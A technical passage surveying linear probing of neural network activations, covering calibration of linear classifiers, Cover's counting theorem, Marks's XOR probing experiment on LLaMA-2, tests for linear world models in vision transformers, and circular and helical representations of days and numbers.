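*Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) gives a general source of such examples. An exponential family is a set of densities of the form g(h)·exp(ηᵀT(h) − A(η)), where only the parameter η varies. If both classes come from the same family, g(h) cancels in the ratio of their densities, so the log-odds are linear in T(h). They are linear in h when T(h) = h, as for Poisson distributions and for gamma distributions with a known shape. For Gaussians with unknown variance, T(h) includes h², which produces the quadratic term.

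Lakkapragada also compared classifiers on data simulated from four families. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency).

| Family | Log-odds linear in h | LDA | QDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | 68.9%, 5.8% | 67.7%, 12.2% | 69.2%, 2.5% |
| Gamma | Yes | 67.7%, 3.6% | 66.6%, 7.7% | 67.9%, 2.7% |
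| Poisson | Yes | 82.2%, 3.1% | 82.2%, 3.4% | 82.2%, 2.2% |
| Weibull | No | 87.2%, 4.5% | 87.2%, 1.9% | 87.2%, 4.1% |

Accuracy reveals little about whether the log-odds are linear. On the Weibull data, all three methods are equally accurate, but logistic regression has more than twice the calibration error of a classifier that uses the correct family (1.7 per cent). On the other three families, its calibration error is within 0.2 percentage points of the correct-family classifier's.

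QDA does worst on the exponential data, even though the covariances are unequal, because it replaces a straight line with a curve that only Gaussian classes would justify. For Gaussian classes with different covariances, the ranking reverses. In one such example in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025), QDA had the best discrimination and calibration, and LDA had the worst.

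LDA and logistic regression can disagree even when the log-odds are linear. For the two exponential distributions above, the true slope is 0.5, but LDA divides the mean difference of 1 by the average variance of 2.5 and gets 0.4. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that LDA benefits from its assumption when the Gaussian model is correct, but logistic regression can be more flexible when that model is wrong.

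If the log-odds are linear, changing the fraction π of inputs with the concept adds a constant to them and doesn't change w. A researcher can test this by training logistic probes on several mixtures of the same two classes. If the weights rotate by more than sampling error, the log-odds are not linear. LDA directions can also rotate. For example, if the covariances are diag(1, 4) without the concept and diag(4, 1) with it, and Δμ = (1, 1), the LDA direction turns by about 26 degrees when π goes from 50 to 90 per cent.

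### Linear log-odds are not separability

If the log-odds are linear, no nonlinear classifier can beat the best linear probe on accuracy, AUROC or log loss. The probe can still be inaccurate, since Gaussian classes with the same covariance have linear log-odds even when they overlap almost completely.

Perfectly separable classes never have linear log-odds. The factor exp(wᵀh + b) is never zero or infinite, so wherever inputs with the concept can occur, inputs without it can occur too. In the uniform square, a probe classifies feature a without error, and the log-odds jump from minus infinity to infinity at the boundary. Larger weights fit this jump better, so the weights of an unpenalized logistic regression grow without limit. As Sadeghi and Becker note, a lightly penalized logistic probe trained on separable data tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes, which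 need not be Σ⁻¹Δμ.

A flat boundary can also be the best one when the log-odds are not linear. When the Laplace classes are equally common, for example, no rule beats a threshold at 2. More generally, suppose two classes are equally common and each density falls with the distance √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) from its own mean μ, at the same rate and with the same Σ. The more likely class is then the one whose mean is closer by this distance, and the points equally close to both means form a flat boundary perpendicular to Σ⁻¹Δμ. LDA finds this boundary, although its probabilities may be wrong.

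Researchers who only want to show that a linear probe can read a concept can therefore ignore the covariances and measure accuracy on new inputs. Interpreting the probe's output as a probability, or claiming that a nonlinear classifier would do no better, requires log-odds that are linear or close to it.

### What the output layer guarantees

For some concepts, there is reason to expect linear log-odds in a language model's last layer, whatever the shape of the classes. Park and colleagues derive the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" as λᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)), where λ is the final activation and γ is a word's output vector. Suppose we label every context where the next word is one of these two with the word that follows. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the log-odds of the label are linear in λ. The two groups of activations then satisfy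 the exponential condition, even if each group's distribution has dozens of peaks.

A concept such as gender covers many word pairs, so its log-odds involve sums of exponentials. If every female word's vector equals its male counterpart's vector plus the same v, the total probability of the female words is exp(λᵀv) times that of the male words, and the log-odds are exactly λᵀv. If the differences are parallel but have different lengths, the log-odds are no longer linear. With two pairs whose differences are v and 3v and whose male words are equally likely, the slope of the log-odds against λᵀv rises from 1 to 3 as λᵀv increases.

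*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes two reasons why these differences should be parallel. In its model of text, each next word corresponds to one combination of binary concepts, and a context determines only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

Their first result concerns contexts that contain no information about a concept. Suppose that, in every such context, the model learns the same odds for the concept whatever the values of the other concepts. This holds if the concepts are independent in the training data. The log-odds of "king" versus "queen" are the dot product of the context's activation and the difference between the two word vectors. If this product is the same for every such pair of words in all these contexts, the differences are parallel except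 for components orthogonal to all of these activations. But because these contexts contain no information about the concept, we can infer little from this result about the activations that a probe has to tell apart.

The other result covers contexts that determine the concept's value. The correct probability of "king" is then 0 in some contexts, which a softmax can approach but never reach, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference between the word vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified loss with fixed context activations, that the direction of this difference converges to the one that separates the two kinds of context with the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the differences for all word pairs become parallel. If the activations are also trained, and training starts from perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference between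 the activations also aligns with the difference between the word vectors, so a probe and a shift would share a direction.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarities between these differences were at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, differences between translated sentences aligned better with the matching word differences than with unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. The theorems also constrain directions but not lengths, so they support the parallel differences in the subspace version more directly than they support linear log-odds.

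Some later work simply assumes the linear form. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) define a linear probe as one that gives the concept's log-odds at every activation, and assume that such a probe has already been found.

### What Concept Component Analysis assumes

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, aim for a more general result. They argue that the final activation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of all the concepts behind the text:

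λ(x) ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x); …; log p(zₗ|x)] + b

Here zᵢ is a concept with a finite number of values, x is the context, and A is a fixed matrix. If a probe can undo A for one binary concept, its output is that concept's log-odds.

The argument assumes that the next word depends on the context only through the concepts, and that the model predicts the next word with exactly the right probabilities. It also needs three further conditions:

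- The differences between word vectors span every dimension of the activation.
- The context leaves almost no uncertainty about any of the concepts.
- Any two of the words used in the proof imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, and become more alike as the remaining uncertainty shrinks.

The condition on uncertainty makes it possible to treat concepts individually. An earlier theorem, in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), expresses the activation in terms of the log-probabilities of whole combinations of concepts. Five binary concepts, for example, have 32 combinations. Computing one concept's log-probability from theirs requires adding probabilities before taking the logarithm, which a linear map cannot do. When the context leaves little uncertainty about the concepts, the probability of a combination is approximately the product of the individual probabilities, so its logarithm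 is approximately the sum of their logarithms.

The condition on words is harder to accept, because "king" and "queen" imply almost opposite probabilities for gender, and words like these make gender readable. The proof also has a gap. To discard a remainder, Liu and colleagues cite a lemma showing that certain weighted sums of log p(z|x) shrink to zero, but those sums are the part of the activation that the theorem is supposed to keep. The proof doesn't show that the remainder shrinks faster, so the approximation could hold only because both parts are negligible.

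Their experiments don't close the gap. To test the condition on uncertainty, they trained linear probes on lists of word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts", and found that less than 0.15 bits of uncertainty usually remained in Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. This shows that the activation at a word reveals individual features of that word, but the theorem requires the context to determine all the concepts together. In a simulation with five binary concepts and ten-dimensional activations, linear probes were 92.3 per cent accurate, but accuracy is a poor test of whether the log-odds are linear.

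Even if the formula holds, recovering one concept's log-odds requires cancelling the contributions of all the others. Linear probes cannot do this for every concept when there are more independently varying concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the problem underdetermined.

### Why earlier layers are different

These arguments all depend on the softmax acting directly on the activation. In a transformer, the final activation λ is the activation h at a middle layer plus the updates u that later layers add (followed, in most models, by a normalization). For a concept whose log-odds are wᵀλ, the log-odds computed from the middle layer would be roughly wᵀh + wᵀu. The first term is linear in h, but u is a nonlinear function of h and depends on the activations at other positions. If the updates contribute little along w, the log-odds may be nearly linear in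 h too, but training doesn't require this.

Attention layers in the middle of the network also contain a softmax, and Park, Nief and colleagues point out that it has the same form as the output layer. The logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights is therefore linear in the query, by the same algebra. That ratio compares how strongly one position attends to two others, and a concept such as French need not correspond to any such comparison.

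The later layers can create the linearity. Suppose a middle layer places the four combinations of a and b at the corners of a square, with a on one axis and b on the other, and the correct next word is "yes" when exactly one of them is true and "no" otherwise. If later layers compute this XOR and the model answers reliably, a linear probe on the final activation gives the log-odds of "yes" against "no". At the middle layer, no linear probe can classify more than three of the four corners correctly.

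## Why high dimension makes separation easy

A linear probe fails to read XOR from the four corners of a square only because the corners lie in a plane. If one corner moves slightly out of the plane, the four points form a tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate them however they are labelled. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a flat boundary can often separate two groups of inputs even when the labels have nothing to do with what the network computes.

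### Counting the separable labellings

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points yes or no. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts how many of these labelings a flat boundary can separate. The count requires the points to be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. Points drawn at random from a continuous density meet this condition with probability 1. Cover and Efron trace the two- and three-dimensional cases of the underlying geometry to Steiner in 1826.

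Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Let A(N, d) be the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions, and take one of them. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, we can tilt it slightly to put the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so A(N, d − 1) of the labellings extend in two ways, and

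A(N + 1, d) = A(N, d) + A(N, d − 1)

A single point has two labellings, and in zero dimensions only "all yes" and "all no" are possible. Starting from these values, the recursion gives

A(N, d) = 2·[C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads.

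If N is at most d + 1, there are at most d tosses, so every labelling is separable. If N is 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, so either heads or tails comes up at most d times, but not both. These two cases are equally likely, so exactly half of the labellings are separable.

In a plane, a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six points. The two labellings of four points that no line can separate depend on where the points lie. For the corners of a square, they are XOR and its complement. In the earlier example, where one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, they are AND and its complement.

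In high dimensions, the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate drops abruptly as the number of points grows. With d = 5,120, the share is about 99 per cent for 10,000 points, half for 10,242 points, and 0.6 per cent for 10,500 points.

### Marks's experiment

Marks's experiment on XOR used the language model LLaMA-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. He took 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their 1,500 negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. He then recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop and trained probes on 80 per cent of the statements.

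This gave him 2,400 training examples, fewer than half the number of dimensions. If their activations are in general position, the equations wᵀhᵢ + b = yᵢ have a solution for any numbers yᵢ, so a linear regression can fit arbitrary targets exactly and a perfect probe exists for every possible labelling. Perfect accuracy on the training set therefore provides no information about the network.

A perfect fit to the training points also doesn't determine how a probe classifies new inputs. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that separate the training points put it on one side and others put it on the other. When there are at most d training points, every new point in general position is ambiguous. So for each statement that Marks held out, some probes with perfect training accuracy give a yes and others a no, and the training procedure determines which probe is used. If the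 labels are random, the chance of ambiguity falls to 10 per cent only at about 11 training points per dimension, or 56,000 statements here. Cover's calculation doesn't account for how real classes cluster or how training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap, both of which can make a probe work on new inputs despite the ambiguity.

So only accuracy on held-out statements is informative. Marks held out 600 statements, and a probe trained on random labels would get 50% of them right, give or take two percentage points.

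His probes almost perfectly predicted has_alice (whether the statement begins with "Alice:"), has_not (whether it contains "not"), and the seemingly useless has_alice XOR has_not. He got similar results when he put the names at the end, and when he replaced the statements with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

These results imply that the shift from has_not isn't constant. Write m₁₀ for the average activation when has_alice is true and has_not is false, and so on. The four combinations are equally common, so the difference between the class means for XOR is

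½·(m₁₀ + m₀₁ − m₀₀ − m₁₁)

This is zero if adding "not" shifts the average activation by the same vector for Alice as for Bob. A probe trained on log loss could then do no better than a constant, by the LEACE theorem. The two shifts must therefore differ, but the difference only has to be large relative to the spread along the probe. It was small relative to the activations' overall variation. Among the principal components (the directions of greatest variance, in descending order), has_not lay along the first and has_alice along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

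In another test, Marks subtracted the average negated activation from the activations of negated statements, and the average unnegated activation from the rest. No linear probe could then read has_not, but probes could still read the XOR. This is because each average appears in the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so subtracting the averages doesn't change the result.

Finally, he shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, because the same word produced the same input vector each time. But the XOR probe was at most 75 per cent accurate, which a probe can achieve by computing OR instead.

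### Two objections

Commenters noticed that some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 per cent on held-out data, which shouldn't happen if the training and test sets are independent. Marks agreed that the sets weren't independent. For example, suppose five of ten statements about India are true, and the training set happens to contain all five along with three false ones. Both statements left for the test set are then false, so a probe that learns to label statements about India as true will do worse than chance on them. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs as a check.

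This dependence probably doesn't explain the XOR result, because it lowers test accuracy. Memorizing cities wouldn't help either, because a statement and its negation have the same name in front but differ in has_not. Their XOR labels are therefore opposite, and a probe that had memorized the label of one would get the other wrong.

The other objection was a partial failure to replicate. A commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and trained probes on a different model. The probes read the name and the sentiment with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but reached at most 75 per cent on the XOR of the two, depending on the layer. The commenter had low confidence in this result, but it suggests that the XOR of two readable features isn't always readable.

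### Why a network might contain useless XORs

XOR becomes readable once a network stores the AND of the two features along a direction of its own, because

a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b)

Most other Boolean functions of a and b would work equally well, so the puzzle is why a network would store any nonlinear combination of two unrelated features.

XORs could become readable by chance, since each layer applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of its inputs. The shuffled network is evidence against this, and so is a commenter's simulation. The commenter passed random vectors through ten untrained layers and could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Real networks do contain redundant copies, though perhaps not enough to make XORs readable this way.

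Marks favored the explanation that a probe combines many features that the model computes for other reasons, each slightly correlated with some Boolean function of a and b. But he found this surprising, because near-perfect accuracy would need either very many such features or very little noise.

Another commenter suggested interference. If the same attention heads carry information about both a and b, they may carry slightly less about a when b is present. The activation for a would then depend systematically on b, which is enough for a probe to detect their XOR. Others thought computing XORs might be useful. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so a model might routinely combine has_not with other features. A model might also compute many combinations in early layers in case later layers use them. If so, training it to be sparse should remove most of them.

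Newgas trained the layer of a toy network only to make ANDs readable, but this useful computation made XORs readable too. After training, each neuron gave each input a weight of about 0.1 or −0.25. For a given pair of inputs, let B₁ be the output of neurons with the positive weight on only the first input, B₂ the output of neurons with the positive weight on only the second, and C the output of neurons with the negative weight on both. If each neuron has a bias of 0.05 and we ignore the other inputs, the XOR of the pair is exactly (20/3)·(B₁ + B₂ − 2C). A readout of the same layer can produce any other Boolean function of the two inputs in the same way.

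Marks also worried that representing the XORs of all features, and the XORs of those, would take exponentially more capacity. For pairs, at least, the capacity needed can be small. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer in which each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both a and b gives a AND b. When few features are active at once, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough for all pairs of m features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, about 10,000 neurons would cover all 500 billion pairs.

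The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. For someone using probes, they all have the same awkward consequence, which is that a probe can work on new inputs even if the concept plays no role in the model. (They also make transfer harder, since a probe trained only where b is false cannot distinguish a from a XOR b.)

### Control tasks

Earlier research on probes was mainly concerned with memorization, which held-out accuracy doesn't rule out if the same words appear in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts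 of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its slight advantage on the real task could easily have come from memorizing words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a table listing the label of each word seen in training solves the control task without learning any parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the method's assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. Control tasks are still used as a baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends them as one. Control tasks don't help with Marks's result, because the XOR of has_alice and has_not follows a rule that also holds for new statements, so a probe can learn it without memorizing anything.

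### Random features are enough

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove that a sufficiently wide random network allows linear probes to succeed on new inputs too. Suppose that ψ(x, ω) is a function of the input x with random parameters ω, such as a cosine with a random frequency, and that its size never exceeds K. Suppose also that the target z(x), which the probe should predict, is a weighted average of all such functions:

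z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ(x, ω)]

where the average is over ω and the mean square of the weights β(ω) is at most B². For many kinds of random function, smooth targets allow a small B.

Suppose the activation consists of the d numbers ψ(x, ωᵢ), where the ωᵢ are independent random draws of ω. A probe with weights β(ωᵢ)/d then outputs the average of d independent terms, each with expected value z(x), so its expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. For example, if K = 1 and B = 3, this bound is 0.01 with 900 random features. A linear probe can therefore decode z accurately from a wide enough network, even if the network has learned nothing about z.

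Cover's theorem applies to every labelling of a limited set of points, whereas this one applies to every input but only to some targets. Testing on new inputs therefore guards against the kind of separability Cover described, but not the kind described here. However, this theorem doesn't show that networks of practical size are wide enough for it to apply. The shuffled LLaMA model had 5,120 dimensions and still failed on XOR.

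### A stricter definition and three tests

Because decoding is so easy, Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property. A network has a linear world model of a set of concepts z if its activations satisfy

h = Wz̃ + μ + ε

Here z̃ is the vector of concepts, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The remainder ε is uncorrelated with z̃, and its variance is at most σ² times that of Wz̃. If σ² is small, the concepts account for nearly all the variation in the activations.

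They propose three tests. The first reverses the usual probe by predicting the activation from the concepts. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that this linear prediction explains. For one binary concept, present in a fraction π of inputs, with the same within-class covariance Σ in both classes, it equals

π(1 − π)‖Δμ‖² / (tr Σ + π(1 − π)‖Δμ‖²)

In the toy network with two languages, this is 1/(4 + 1), so language explains 20 per cent of the variance even though a probe decodes it perfectly. Adding formality to the set of concepts raises the reverse R² to 1, so the score depends on which concepts the researcher lists. Because r concepts can explain variance in at most r directions, the score cannot exceed the share of the variance in the r leading principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report it as a fraction of that share.

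The second test checks whether the concepts lie in the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. It rescales the first r principal components to equal variance and measures what fraction of them the concepts predict on average. The third test trains a probe under one condition, such as one visual style, and tries it under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests in a simulation. The concepts were the two coordinates of a random point in a square. They used fixed random cosines to turn the coordinates into 256 numbers, which they fed into a two-layer ReLU network. They left some networks at their initial random weights and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout. Once the width reached about 100, linear probes could decode the coordinates from a random network as well as from a trained one.

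At width 1,024, the trained networks had a decoding R² of 1.000 with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). But the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, compared with about 0.2 for random networks. This is probably because reading a concept from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty pushes the concepts into directions with more variance. The other tests separated trained from random networks less clearly at this width. Even in the random network, the concepts predicted 71 per cent of the two leading components after rescaling.

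### Results on vision transformers

The main experiments used drawings of four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a Western style. Each style had 10,000 images, and the concepts were the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions. Each table cell gives the result for a pretrained image network, then for the same architecture with random weights. The last row gives the results for the images themselves, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

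| Network | Decoding R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling | Leading directions | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
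| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | – | – |

Pretraining improved decoding, so random features don't fully explain the probes' success at these widths. Pretraining increased the reverse R² by a much larger factor, but the positions still explained at most about a quarter of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that these networks lie between a random feature map and a linear world model. They found a similar pattern with photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, where pretrained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling and random ones 7 to 11 per cent.

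A linear probe decodes the positions better from raw pixels than from any of the networks, and it also reaches a larger fraction of the ceiling on pixels. So the comparison with random weights shows that pretraining changed something, but not that the network arranges its activations around position more than the image already did.

On some simpler datasets, the random networks had a higher reverse R² than the pretrained ones. For dSprites, which consists of plain shapes on a plain background, the base DINOv3 model had a higher decoding R² after pretraining than with random weights (0.42 versus 0.16) but a lower reverse R² (0.09 versus 0.61). Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such images, so a network that stays close to its input gets a high reverse R² without learning anything. Which network scores higher can also depend on how the researcher encodes the concepts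 as numbers, and the order changed with the encoding in two of the six combinations of transformer and simple dataset.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores on the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the listed concepts. Low scores don't rule out other kinds of structure, since a network that encodes a concept faithfully along a curve would fail these tests.

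### Must a concept dominate the variance?

Very few concepts in a large network could count as linearly represented if each had to account for a large share of the variance. In the earlier example with a million random feature vectors, each feature accounts for about a millionth of the variance, yet its probe has a κ of about 3.2. The definitions of linear storage and linear readout that Garg and colleagues use don't require any one feature to account for a large share.

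The share of variance also depends on the coordinates. If we stretch the second coordinate of the toy network by a factor of ten and undo this in the next layer, the network computes the same function. But formality's variance along that coordinate rises from 2 to 200, while its variance along the first stays at 2. Language still contributes a variance of 1, so its share of the total falls from 20 per cent to 1/(202 + 1), or about 0.5 per cent. The share also depends on the dataset. Has_alice lay along the third principal component partly because Marks's statements varied in few other ways.

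The results for the three DINOv3 models also count against the requirement. Decoding improved from the smallest model to the largest, while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. It would be odd to say that the largest model represents position less linearly just because it also represents more of everything else. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to have linear world models, and they regard the definition as one end of a scale.

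Variance still matters in practice, because concepts that account for a small share of it are harder to find from a few examples. A high share would also have helped to distinguish has_alice from the XOR. Kutluozen and colleagues predict that steering along directions from networks that fail their tests will work on familiar inputs but less well on new combinations, though they haven't tested this.

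Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also go beyond accuracy by estimating how many dimensions a random projection of the activations must keep for the classes to remain separable. By Cover's theorem, the number is about 128 for 256 points with no structure. Points that cluster by class need fewer. They applied the measure to Ministral 3 8B Reasoning as it evaluated Boolean expressions step by step. Just before the model wrote the answer to a step, the activations for "true" and "false" became separable in relatively few dimensions. Soon afterwards the measure returned almost to its random baseline, but probes for that answer stayed above 90 per cent accuracy for the next two steps.

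Chun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between information the model retains and information ready for use. The measurements show that the separation became less robust to losing dimensions, but a later layer whose weights match the probe's could still read the answer.

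## Concepts that a single direction cannot carry

The conditions so far concern concepts that are either present or absent, but many concepts have more than two values. Suppose that a network places the seven days of the week in order at the corners of a regular heptagon in two of its dimensions. A line can cut any one corner off the heptagon, so a linear probe can distinguish Tuesday from all the other days. It can also separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. By Cover's formula, a line can produce 44 of the 128 ways to divide the days into two labelled classes.

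A constant shift does not describe "one day later", because that change moves Monday's activation one way and Thursday's nearly the opposite way. The seven steps around the circle add up to zero, so the mean difference is also zero.

A linear probe also separates neighbouring days by less than the distance between them. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, but along the direction of a probe for Tuesday, Tuesday lies only 0.38 beyond Monday and Wednesday. For twelve months, the same margin is 0.13.

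Some concepts cannot fit on a line. According to a theorem by Modell and colleagues, summarized in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), if a network maps a concept's values to activations continuously and gives each value its own activation, the activations have the same topology as the concept. Time of day forms a loop, which needs at least two dimensions because on a line the activation would have to retrace its path to return to midnight. The seven days of the week, treated as separate values, could still lie on a line.

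### When a feature needs several dimensions

Any two features make a two-dimensional one if a researcher lists them together, as with latitude and longitude. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for features that don't come apart in this way. They call a feature f reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

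- **Separable:** a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. Here δ(b) puts all its probability at b = 0, and the two components don't overlap.

Latitude and longitude might be separable. A code that gives each breed of dog its own direction is a mixture, because only one breed is active at a time. A Gaussian feature is always separable, because its coordinates along its principal axes are independent. A circular feature is not separable, because the cosine of the angle determines the sine up to its sign, even though the two are uncorrelated.

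Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²])

The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index M is the largest share of the feature's active inputs that fits into any narrow band around a line (or a flat surface, in more dimensions). A feature is a good candidate for irreducibility if S is high and M is low.

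For a regular heptagon without noise, S is 1.95 bits. With ε = 0.1, M is 2/7, or about 0.29, because no such band holds more than two corners. If each day had its own direction instead, M would be 6/7. For the weekday activations that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.475.

Engels and colleagues found these activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from each group alone and calculated both indices. Among 1,000 groups, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and all three formed circles in calendar order. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

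One awkward consequence of the definition is that irreducibility depends on the inner product, because the definition allows rotations but no other linear changes of coordinates. Suppose that formality and length vary independently and uniformly, and that formality moves the activation along (1, 1) while length moves it along (1, 0). The activations then fill a parallelogram. Independent coordinates would fill a rectangle, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent, and the pair counts as irreducible. A linear change of coordinates that made the two vectors perpendicular would make the pair reducible.

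Taken literally, the mixture condition also makes any finite set of exact points reducible, because a line through two of them contains a nonzero share of the distribution. So whether weekdays are irreducible in the strict sense depends on how the activations spread around and between the seven days.

### Whether models use the circle

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of the 144 month questions. The researchers trained a linear map from the activation's five leading principal components at the day's position to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers,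 this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the other day's whole activation, and usually more than substituting only its five leading components. When they tried points at other distances from the centre, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

This shows that the models read the day from the plane, but not that they do arithmetic by rotating around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. At the last position in the prompt, the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, before the month circle appears there at layers 22 to 25. Transplanting part of the activation from "6+8=" into a month question usually made the model answer February. The reverse transplant often produced 14 and never a month.

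The points between the days may also have meaning. In Anthropic's 2024 note on linear representations, Chris Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on" moved Mistral's activations towards the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane, and moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described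 as seven discrete states. This may not hold for concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving activations along fitted curves for colour and temperature changed the models' outputs smoothly.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an order as well as repeating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activation for each number a from 0 to 99 in three language models with

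h = C·[a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where C is a fitted matrix and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry is a straight line, and the others are circles. (The circle of period 2 is really a line too, because its sine is zero at every whole number. It records whether the number is even.)

They tested the fit on addition problems by changing one of the numbers and then transplanting activations from the original problem. In GPT-J, transplanting the whole activation raised the model's score for the original answer by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, an equally large set of principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial function of the number by 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably isn't the models' whole representation of a number.

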